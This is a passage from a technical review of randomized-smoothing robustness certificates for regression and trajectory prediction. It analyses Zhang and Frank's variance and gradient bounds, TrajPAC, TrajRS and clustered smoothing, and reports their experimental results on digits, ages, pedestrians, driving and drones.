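The smoothed predictor has a gradient even if f is not continuous, because averaging over Gaussian noise makes it smooth. By Stein's lemma, this gradient is

G = E[f(x + e)·e]/σ²,

so the user can estimate it from the outputs and the noise vectors, without access to the inside of the model. Zhang and Frank use its length ‖G‖ to tighten the certificate to

√(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R‖G‖.

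The terms come from splitting f into two parts, the linear function that best fits it over the noisy copies and a remainder. The linear part has slope ‖G‖ and accounts for σ²‖G‖² of the variance. An input change of size R moves its average by at most R‖G‖. The remainder accounts for the other C − σ²‖G‖². It has no slope, so the linear part of r − 1 cannot move the remainder's average, and the Cauchy-Schwarz step can subtract R²/σ² from the variance of r.

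The variance doesn't show how much of the scatter comes from a slope, so a certificate based on it has to cover the most harmful split. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, σ = 0.2 and R = 0.1. Using the variance alone, the bound on the shift is 0.27 metres. If the gradient is known to be zero, the bound falls to 0.09 metres. It is 0.20 metres for a gradient of 1.25 metres of output per metre of input, and 0.25 metres for a gradient of 2.5, the largest possible with this variance. No gradient gives a bound above 0.27 metres, so a user who cannot estimate the gradient reliably can still use the variance bound.

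The gain is greatest at small R/σ, where the shift of a model with zero gradient grows with the square of the radius instead of in proportion to it. At R/σ = 2 there is almost no gain, since the bound for a zero gradient is 7.0 standard deviations instead of 7.3.

### Putting the range back

If the outputs also lie between −M and M, the exponential worst function is impossible once it passes M. Zhang and Frank prove that the new worst function is a clipped one. It has the form

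clip((w(t) − μt − ν)/(2λ)),

where t is the position along the gradient, w = r − 1, and clipping keeps the output within the limits. The function is centred, so its limits are −M and M minus the mean. The numbers λ, μ and ν make it match the known variance, gradient and mean. There is no closed formula for them, so a computer finds them numerically and then searches for the largest radius within the tolerance.

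This certificate connects the two earlier ones. When M is large, clipping hardly matters and the result is the certificate without a range. When the variance is M² − E², the largest the limits allow for a mean E, it adds no information. The worst function then takes only the values −M and M, as in mean smoothing.

How much a loose range widens the certified interval now depends on R/σ. Suppose the outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and we have no information about the gradient. At R/σ = 0.5, the unclipped worst function exceeds 10 metres for only about one noisy copy in ten million, so the interval is ±0.27 metres whether the range is ±10 metres, ±1,000 metres or infinite. At R/σ = 2, clipping to ±10 metres reduces the interval from ±3.7 to about ±2.5 metres. Even an infinitely loose range can't widen it beyond ±3.7 metres, whereas mean smoothing gives ±9.5 metres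 for a range of ±10 metres, and that interval grows in proportion to the range.

The printed algorithm computes only the largest possible rise in the prediction. The largest possible fall is the same size when no range is given, but with a range the two differ if the mean is not at the centre of the range, because a prediction near the upper limit has more room to fall than to rise. A user should therefore run the algorithm again with the signs of all outputs reversed and keep the smaller of the two radii.

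### Results for digits and ages

Zhang and Frank tested the version without a range only on three simple functions of two inputs. With 5,000 noisy copies, it certified larger average radii than α-smoothing, the trimmed-mean method of Rekavandi and colleagues, on all three functions at both tolerances they tried. For a quadratic function and a tolerance of 0.2, the average radius was 0.114, compared with 0.073 for α-smoothing. On image data they always supplied a range, and they neither varied M nor compared the bounded and unbounded versions. Their experiments therefore don't show how much a loose range reduces the certified radius in practice.

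One image task was to predict the angle of a rotated handwritten digit to within 10 degrees. At each method's best noise level, the average certified radius over 100 images was 0.210 with the variance and gradient, 0.120 with α-smoothing and 0.090 with the variance alone. The comparison is less simple at individual noise levels.

| σ | Variance | Variance and gradient | α-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
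| 0.06 | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.120 |
| 0.12 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.049 |
| 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.156 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.064 | 0.207 | 0 |

(The confidence levels in this table differ slightly between methods, which is why its largest value is 0.207 and not 0.210.)

At the lowest noise level, α-smoothing has the largest radius. Adding the gradient as a constraint reduces the radius there from 0.090 to 0.078. An extra constraint cannot reduce the radius in an exact calculation, so the drop presumably comes from estimation or numerical error.

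The largest radii come from a noise level at which the model seems to have stopped working. By the variance formula, the variance-only radius of 0.064 implies that the noisy predictions have a standard deviation of about 117 degrees, compared with 104 degrees for angles drawn at random from the whole circle. The average of such predictions depends very little on the image, so its gradient is close to zero and its certified radius is large.

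Zhang and Frank nevertheless report that at σ = 0.75, 95 per cent of the predictions are correct to within 10 degrees and have a certified radius of at least 0.15. The average error is about 4 degrees, close to the base model's 4.5 degrees without noise. The appendix attributes these predictions to both the base model and the smoothed model. They are probably the base model's, since averages of such widely scattered angles could hardly be that accurate.

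The other task was the age estimation described earlier, with a tolerance of 6 years, M = 116 and 5,000 noisy copies. All methods had their largest radii at σ = 0.75, where the average radius was 2.152 with the variance and gradient, 1.651 with the variance alone and 0.817 with α-smoothing. For the two new certificates, R/σ is between 2 and 3, which is high enough for the choice of M to matter.

Here too, stability may come from the model ignoring the image. The variance-only radii imply that the predicted ages scatter by roughly 2 years at σ = 0.06 but by less than 1 year at σ = 0.75, although the noise is more than ten times as strong. One explanation is that the model assigns about the same age to any face buried in that much noise. α-smoothing, which requires outputs near the base model's prediction, certified nothing for 59 of the 100 photographs. On those, nearly half or more of the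 noisy predictions were over 6 years from the base model's. Zhang and Frank's plot shows that the smoothed model's error increases with σ.

The methods' results also aren't directly comparable, because the "success probability" of 0.9 used for all of them means different things. For α-smoothing it is the chance that an individual prediction is acceptable, while for the new certificates it is the confidence that the certificate is correct.

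### Checking the certificates with attacks

Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed digit model at σ = 0.5, looking for the smallest input change that moved its prediction by more than 10 degrees. On 98 of 100 images, the attack found no such change within the certified radius, and on 18 of these it found none up to a size of 5. Where it succeeded, the smallest change it found averaged 3.4 times the certified radius, so either the certificates are loose or the attack was weak.

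On the other two images, the certified radius was 2.6 and 1.5 times the size of a successful attack. Zhang and Frank attribute these failures to sampling error, which is possible at their 95 per cent confidence level. Another possible cause is that the attack targeted a different predictor. The certificate covers the ordinary average of the angles, whereas the attack used a circular average, which accounts for angles wrapping around. So neither the 98 successes nor the two failures directly test what the certificate covers.

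### How the range returns in estimation

A sample variance is as vulnerable to rare outputs as a sample average. Suppose one noisy output in 100,000 is 100 kilometres and all others are 0. About 90 per cent of samples of 10,000 copies contain only zeros. For those samples, the estimated variance and its estimated error are both 0, so the certified interval has zero width. But an input change within the radius can raise the true average from 1 metre to 8.3 metres.

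Zhang and Frank base their limits for the variance and the gradient on the normal approximation mentioned earlier, so finite-sample validity "is not guaranteed". They consider the approximation highly accurate with 10,000 copies or more, but they used only 5,000 for the ages and the three simple functions. In the digit experiments they also treat the estimated mean as exact. The Bahadur-Savage theorem described earlier rules out a useful interval for the mean without further assumptions, and the same kind of rare output rules one out for the variance.

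The gradient is even harder to estimate when the input contains many numbers. For one photograph with σ = 0.06, the reported variance is 0.971 and the reported squared gradient, ‖G‖², is 769. But σ²‖G‖² cannot exceed the variance, so the squared gradient can be at most 270. The reported certified radius, 0.1088, is exactly what the variance formula gives without a gradient.

The likely reason is that their estimator multiplies each noise vector by the predicted age, about 28 years. With 12,288 input numbers and 10,000 copies, the sampling error of the squared gradient is about 3,500. Multiplying by the deviation from the average age instead would reduce the error to about 4, and it would leave the true gradient unchanged because the noise has mean zero. Computing that average on separate noisy copies would keep the estimate unbiased. The problem is much smaller for a walking path, which has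 only 18 input numbers.

### Finite-sample limits with a known range

If the outputs do lie in a known range, the user can get valid limits without the normal approximation. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a margin for the mean that uses the observed spread of the outputs. If S is their sample standard deviation, then with probability at least 1 − β, the true mean exceeds the sample average by no more than

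S·√(2·ln(2/β)/n) + 7(u − l)·ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)).

The same margin holds on the other side, with another chance β of failure. The part that depends on the range shrinks as 1/n, while Hoeffding's margin shrinks only as 1/√n. The table shows both margins for a range of 20 metres, S = 0.5 metres and a total failure probability of 5 per cent.

| Noisy copies | Hoeffding's margin (m) | Part from the spread (m) | Part from the range (m) | Total from Maurer and Pontil (m) |
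|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 2.07 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.035 |

The margin is about an eighth of Hoeffding's with 10,000 copies, but only slightly smaller than Hoeffding's with 100. The range accounts for nearly all of the margin at 100 copies.

The variance certificate needs a limit on the true standard deviation as well, and there the range disappears more slowly. Maurer and Pontil show that with probability at least 1 − β the true standard deviation is at most

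S + (u − l)·√(2·ln(1/β)/(n − 1)).

For a range of 20 metres and β = 0.05, this adds 4.9 metres to the limit with 100 copies and 0.49 metres with 10,000. With 10,000 copies, the limit is still almost twice the observed 0.5 metres.

The next table combines the two results into an interval around the sample average, with a total failure probability of 5 per cent. The outputs average 0 metres and lie between −10 and 10 metres. The intervals for the median are calculated assuming roughly normal outputs, though the median's guarantee doesn't require that assumption.

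| Noisy copies | S (m) | Mean and range (m) | Variance and range (m) | Median (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | ±6.0 | ±5.7 | ±0.4 |
| 100 | 3.54 | ±6.0 | ±8.3 | ±2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±4.1 | ±0.6 | ±0.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.54 | ±4.1 | ±2.3 | ±1.9 |

With the 100 copies that Bahari and colleagues used, measuring the variance would therefore not have been enough to fix the clamped mean. With 10,000 copies, the clamped mean does nearly as well as the median, provided the range is reasonable. Widening the range to ±100 metres increases the clamped mean's interval from ±0.6 metres to ±3.4 metres, while the median's stays the same.

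## How do other trajectory certificates handle unbounded predictions?

Other trajectory certificates need no output range because they allow some share of the predictions to be arbitrarily wrong. A 2023 method exempts a small share of the possible input changes from its guarantee. *TrajRS* requires only half of the noisy predictions to stay close to the true path. Clustered smoothing limits how often a prediction can fall outside a set of boxes, but not how far outside.

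### A linear fit to the error

*TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) certifies the original predictor instead of a smoothed one. It defines two properties, each of which must hold for every permitted input change. A predictor has label robustness if its predictions stay within a distance s of the true path. It has pure robustness if they stay within s of a path it could have predicted for the unaltered input. The distance is averaged over the 12 predicted positions. A car could check only pure robustness while driving, because checking label robustness requires knowing the true path.

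The method works as follows.

1. Change every observed coordinate of the pedestrian and the neighbours by a random amount of at most r, and repeat this thousands of times.
2. Run the predictor on each changed input and record the distance.
3. Fit a linear function of the input coordinates to these distances. Choose its coefficients so that the largest gap λ between the function and any recorded distance is as small as possible.
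4. Find the function's largest value over all permitted changes and add λ. If the total is below s, the predictor passes.

The last step is easy because a linear function is always largest at a corner of the permitted box. If the total exceeds s, the method runs the predictor at that corner, which may give a real counterexample. If neither the corner nor any of the samples violates the limit, the method returns "unknown".

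The guarantee has two parameters, a failure probability β and an exempt share ε. With probability at least 1 − β, at most a share ε of random input changes give a distance more than λ away from the linear function. This requires at least

(2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

samples, where T is the number of observed positions and N the number of neighbours. Zhang and colleagues used ε = β = 0.01 and T = 8, which gives about 4,300 samples for a pedestrian alone and 36,000 for one with ten neighbours. The method needs no output range because the predictor can do anything on the exempt inputs.

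Simply counting the samples on which the predictor stays within s proves more than this theorem. To pass the test, a predictor must stay within s on every sample used for the final fit. If it does so on 459 random samples, one can be 99 per cent confident that it exceeds s on less than 1 per cent of the permitted changes. With the 12,000 samples that Zhang and colleagues used for most final fits, the limit is about 0.04 per cent. The test also requires the linear function to stay below s at the corners, which is why they call their result far stronger than a count. This requirement makes the test stricter, but it does not prove that the predictor itself stays within s there.

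Even 0.04 per cent of the inputs can form a large region. For a pedestrian alone, the permitted changes fill a 16-dimensional box, and a box 61 per cent as wide in every dimension has less than 0.04 per cent of that volume. Random samples rarely fall in such a region, but an attacker can deliberately choose inputs from it.

Zhang and colleagues tested four predictors on 15 recorded paths from ETH/UCY, a collection of pedestrian recordings from five scenes. They let each coordinate change by up to 3 centimetres, which allows a change of up to 12 centimetres in Euclidean norm over the 16 coordinates of one path. The tolerance was 1 metre for label robustness and 0.5 metres for pure robustness. They attacked two of the predictors with projected gradient descent and found no violation in any case that had passed.

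Random sampling can miss larger errors. For the predictor MemoNet, with r raised to 10 centimetres, the largest error among the random samples was 1.14 metres, while an input found using the linear function gave an error of 1.19 metres. Both were below the computed upper limit of 1.49 metres. All these errors are for the best of 20 predicted paths, so the other 19 can be much worse.

Bahari and colleagues correctly criticise the method because its result depends on the distribution of the sampled noise: ε is a share of uniformly drawn changes. They also object that it often needs over 30,000 samples. The experiments used 42,000 for the predictors Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, 32,000 for MemoNet, and 7,000 for MID, a slow diffusion model. At the reported speed, MID's 7,000 samples take about 14 hours. Bahari and colleagues used only 100 noisy copies, but they left out the margin for sampling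 error.

Their remaining objection is that the method is probabilistic and doesn't guarantee robustness. But every certificate computed from random samples, including theirs, has some probability of failure. The important difference is that a correct smoothing certificate covers every input change within the radius, while Zhang and colleagues' result exempts a share of them. However, the smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed predictor, whereas Zhang and colleagues' result applies to the original one.

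### Turning a path into a yes-or-no answer

*TrajRS* asks one question about each noisy copy of the input: is the prediction within a distance s of the true path? The answer is yes or no, so the theorem for classifiers applies however large the coordinates are. Let p be the share of noisy copies for which the answer is yes. If p is above one half, then at least half of the answers remain yes for every input change of size at most

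R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

This is the radius that Rekavandi and colleagues derived for a single noisy run, with an acceptance region centred on the true path and P = 0.5. Up to half of the noisy predictions may therefore be unacceptable after an attack. Requiring 90 per cent of them to be acceptable would subtract 1.28σ from every radius.

The question has two versions. In the first, the answer is yes if the closest of 20 predicted paths is within s. In the second, practically all predicted paths must be within s. To check the second, the method draws 1,000 predictions for each noisy copy, and at most one may be farther away than s. With 1,000 noisy copies, a single certificate takes a million predictions.

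Both versions require the true path, so the certificate can score a predictor on recorded data, but a car cannot use it to decide how much room to leave. A live version would have to replace the true path with one known at the time, such as a fixed earlier prediction.

The theorem also doesn't cover the path that the system outputs. *TrajRS* groups the predictions from all noisy copies into clusters and outputs the most central path of a cluster. The algorithm checks only on the unaltered input that this path is within s of the true one. After an attack, at least half of the noisy predictions still pass, but the new central path could be more than s from the true path.

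#### Radii on recorded paths

The experiments with the best of 20 paths used 500 test examples from ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset, whose paths are measured in pixels. Noise levels on ETH/UCY ranged from 0.1 to 1 metre. The main measure is the certified safety rate, the share of examples with at least a given radius and a smoothed prediction within s.

The published curves fall slowly as the radius grows, then drop abruptly because of the sample size. Even if the answer is yes for all 10,000 noisy copies, the user can only conclude that p is above about 0.9992, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ.

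Up to this drop, the smoothed predictors' certified safety rates were higher than the original predictors' safety rates under a gradient attack. Attacks can only overstate safety, and correct certificates can only understate it. The comparison is therefore evidence that smoothing helped, although the two rates use slightly different definitions of "safe".

The tolerance on ETH/UCY was generous, allowing an average error of 2 metres. If someone walks at 1.3 metres per second and the model predicts 0.54, the average error is just under 2 metres, so the prediction passes even though its final position is 3.6 metres off.

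Smoothing affected accuracy differently for each predictor. At σ = 1 metre, the average error of the best of 20 paths fell from 0.29 to 0.26 metres for Trajectron++ but rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres for MemoNet. These figures depend on using the true path to choose the best cluster.

The stricter version was tested on individual paths. The table gives the certified radii in metres for one path from ETH/UCY, with σ = 0.3 and 1,000 noisy copies.

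| Predictor | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

At this noise level, 0.73 is the highest value that 1,000 copies can certify, so the table cannot be used to rank Trajectron++ and MID. If 90 per cent of the answers had to stay yes, this maximum would fall to 0.34. The columns for 4 and 5 metres also require little accuracy, since even predicting that an ordinary walker stands still gives an average error of only 3.4 metres.

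The radii also cover less than the definitions in *TrajRS* suggest. The definitions allow every observed path to change by r, but the theorem limits the combined change across all paths to r. With ten neighbours, a radius of 0.73 metres allows each path to change by only 0.22 metres if all the paths change equally.

### Keeping several futures apart

The method in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, which keeps left and right turns apart, works as follows.

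1. Run the predictor on a first batch of noisy copies and cluster the outputs.
2. Draw a box around most of the outputs in each cluster, without letting the boxes overlap. Every possible output then belongs to the region of its nearest box.
3. To make a prediction, run the predictor on N noisy copies. Pick a region at random, with a probability equal to its share of the outputs, and output the trimmed mean of the outputs in that region.
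4. To certify it, use fresh noisy copies to estimate how often outputs fall in each region and each box. Then allow for the most that an input change of size R can alter these probabilities.

As with ordinary trimming, a region's trimmed mean must lie inside its box if at most a share α of the region's outputs fall outside it, however far, so the method doesn't need a bounded output range.

The certificate limits how often the prediction can miss all the boxes, but it doesn't guarantee which box it lands in. In the earlier fork example, the model predicted a left turn for 45 per cent of the noisy copies. With R/σ = 0.5, an attack could move this share to anywhere between 27 and 65 per cent, so a planner has to prepare for both turns.

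#### A loose bound and a fixed partition

The certified probability can be very low. Suppose 98 per cent of the outputs in each cluster at the fork lie inside that cluster's box, α is 0.4, N is large and R/σ = 0.5. The theorem then guarantees only about a 27 per cent chance that the prediction lands in a box, although a single noisy run, without any clustering, has at least a 94 per cent chance of landing in one of the two boxes.

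The theorem is loose because it assumes the worst case for each box separately. It lowers the left box's probability to 26 per cent and the right box's to 34 per cent, although no single input change can cause both drops. Also applying the 94 per cent limit for the two boxes together would raise the guarantee to nearly 100 per cent. This improvement is derived from the theorem and does not appear in the paper. According to the paper, extra clusters can make the bounds more conservative.

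A deployed system also has to use the same regions for x and x + δ. If it clusters the outputs separately for each input, an attacker can move the regions, just as they could move a clamping range centred on f(x). The paper mentions this condition in a footnote and leaves regions that depend on the input to future work. A fixed set of regions for all inputs would satisfy the condition, but would fit each input's clusters less well.

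#### Driving and flying experiments

The driving test used L-GAP, a simulator dataset in which a driver either turns left in front of an oncoming car or waits for it to pass. A predictor called TrajFlow forecast the turning vehicle's path over the next 2 seconds. The oncoming car drove on if the smoothed prediction gave at least a 95 per cent chance that the turning driver would wait. That decision counted as risky if the driver turned.

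Over 200 cases, plain averaging led to risky decisions 7.5 per cent of the time, trimmed averaging 16.5 per cent and clustering 2.5 per cent. Averaging merges turning and waiting into one prediction, which can understate the uncertainty. However, excessive caution also lowers the share of risky decisions, since a car that always waited would score zero.

The abstract reports that clustering gives a 27 per cent smaller distance to the "groundtruth distribution" than trimmed averaging. The experiments measure this distance to the unsmoothed predictor's outputs under noise, not to recorded paths, so the result shows that clustering better preserves the predictor's range of futures, but not that the predictions are more accurate.

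In a second test, a simulated quadrotor had to fly through one of two gaps between obstacles. The original controller crashed in 36 of 100 flights, the trimmed average in 41 and the clustered version in 10. Trimmed averaging tended to steer between the two gaps and into the obstacles. The certificate covers one control action at a time, so it gives no limit on crashes over a whole flight.

### Smoothing without a certificate

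Schumann and colleagues do not prove a bound, so they can average the raw outputs without needing a range. The table shows average errors in metres, with σ = 0.25 for all smoothed predictors. The last two columns are for attacks that can shift the observed path by up to 0.25 metres and 1 metre, respectively.

| Predictor and data | Noise added to | No attack | 0.25 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
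| Trajectron++, roundabouts | nothing | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | controls | 0.53 | 2.82 | 4.88 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | controls, in training too | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| Trajectron++, simulator | nothing | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| Trajectron++, simulator | positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, simulator | nothing | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
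| ADAPT, simulator | controls | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

On the roundabouts, smoothing protected Trajectron++ best when training also used noise. Without noise in training, smoothing with σ = 1 on the vehicle's controls raised Trajectron++'s error there under the weakest attack from 4.99 to 10.60 metres. On the simulator data, smoothing made almost no difference to the same predictor.

The attacks may not have been as strong as possible. Smoothed ADAPT has a lower error under the 1-metre attack than under the 0.25-metre one. An attacker who can shift the path by 1 metre can also make every smaller change, so an attack designed for the smoothed predictor should do at least as much damage at the higher limit. This suggests that the attacks targeted the original predictor, though Schumann and colleagues do not say which one they used. An attack on the smoothed predictor could cause larger errors,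 and these errors have no bound unless the raw outputs are limited, for example by an output range.
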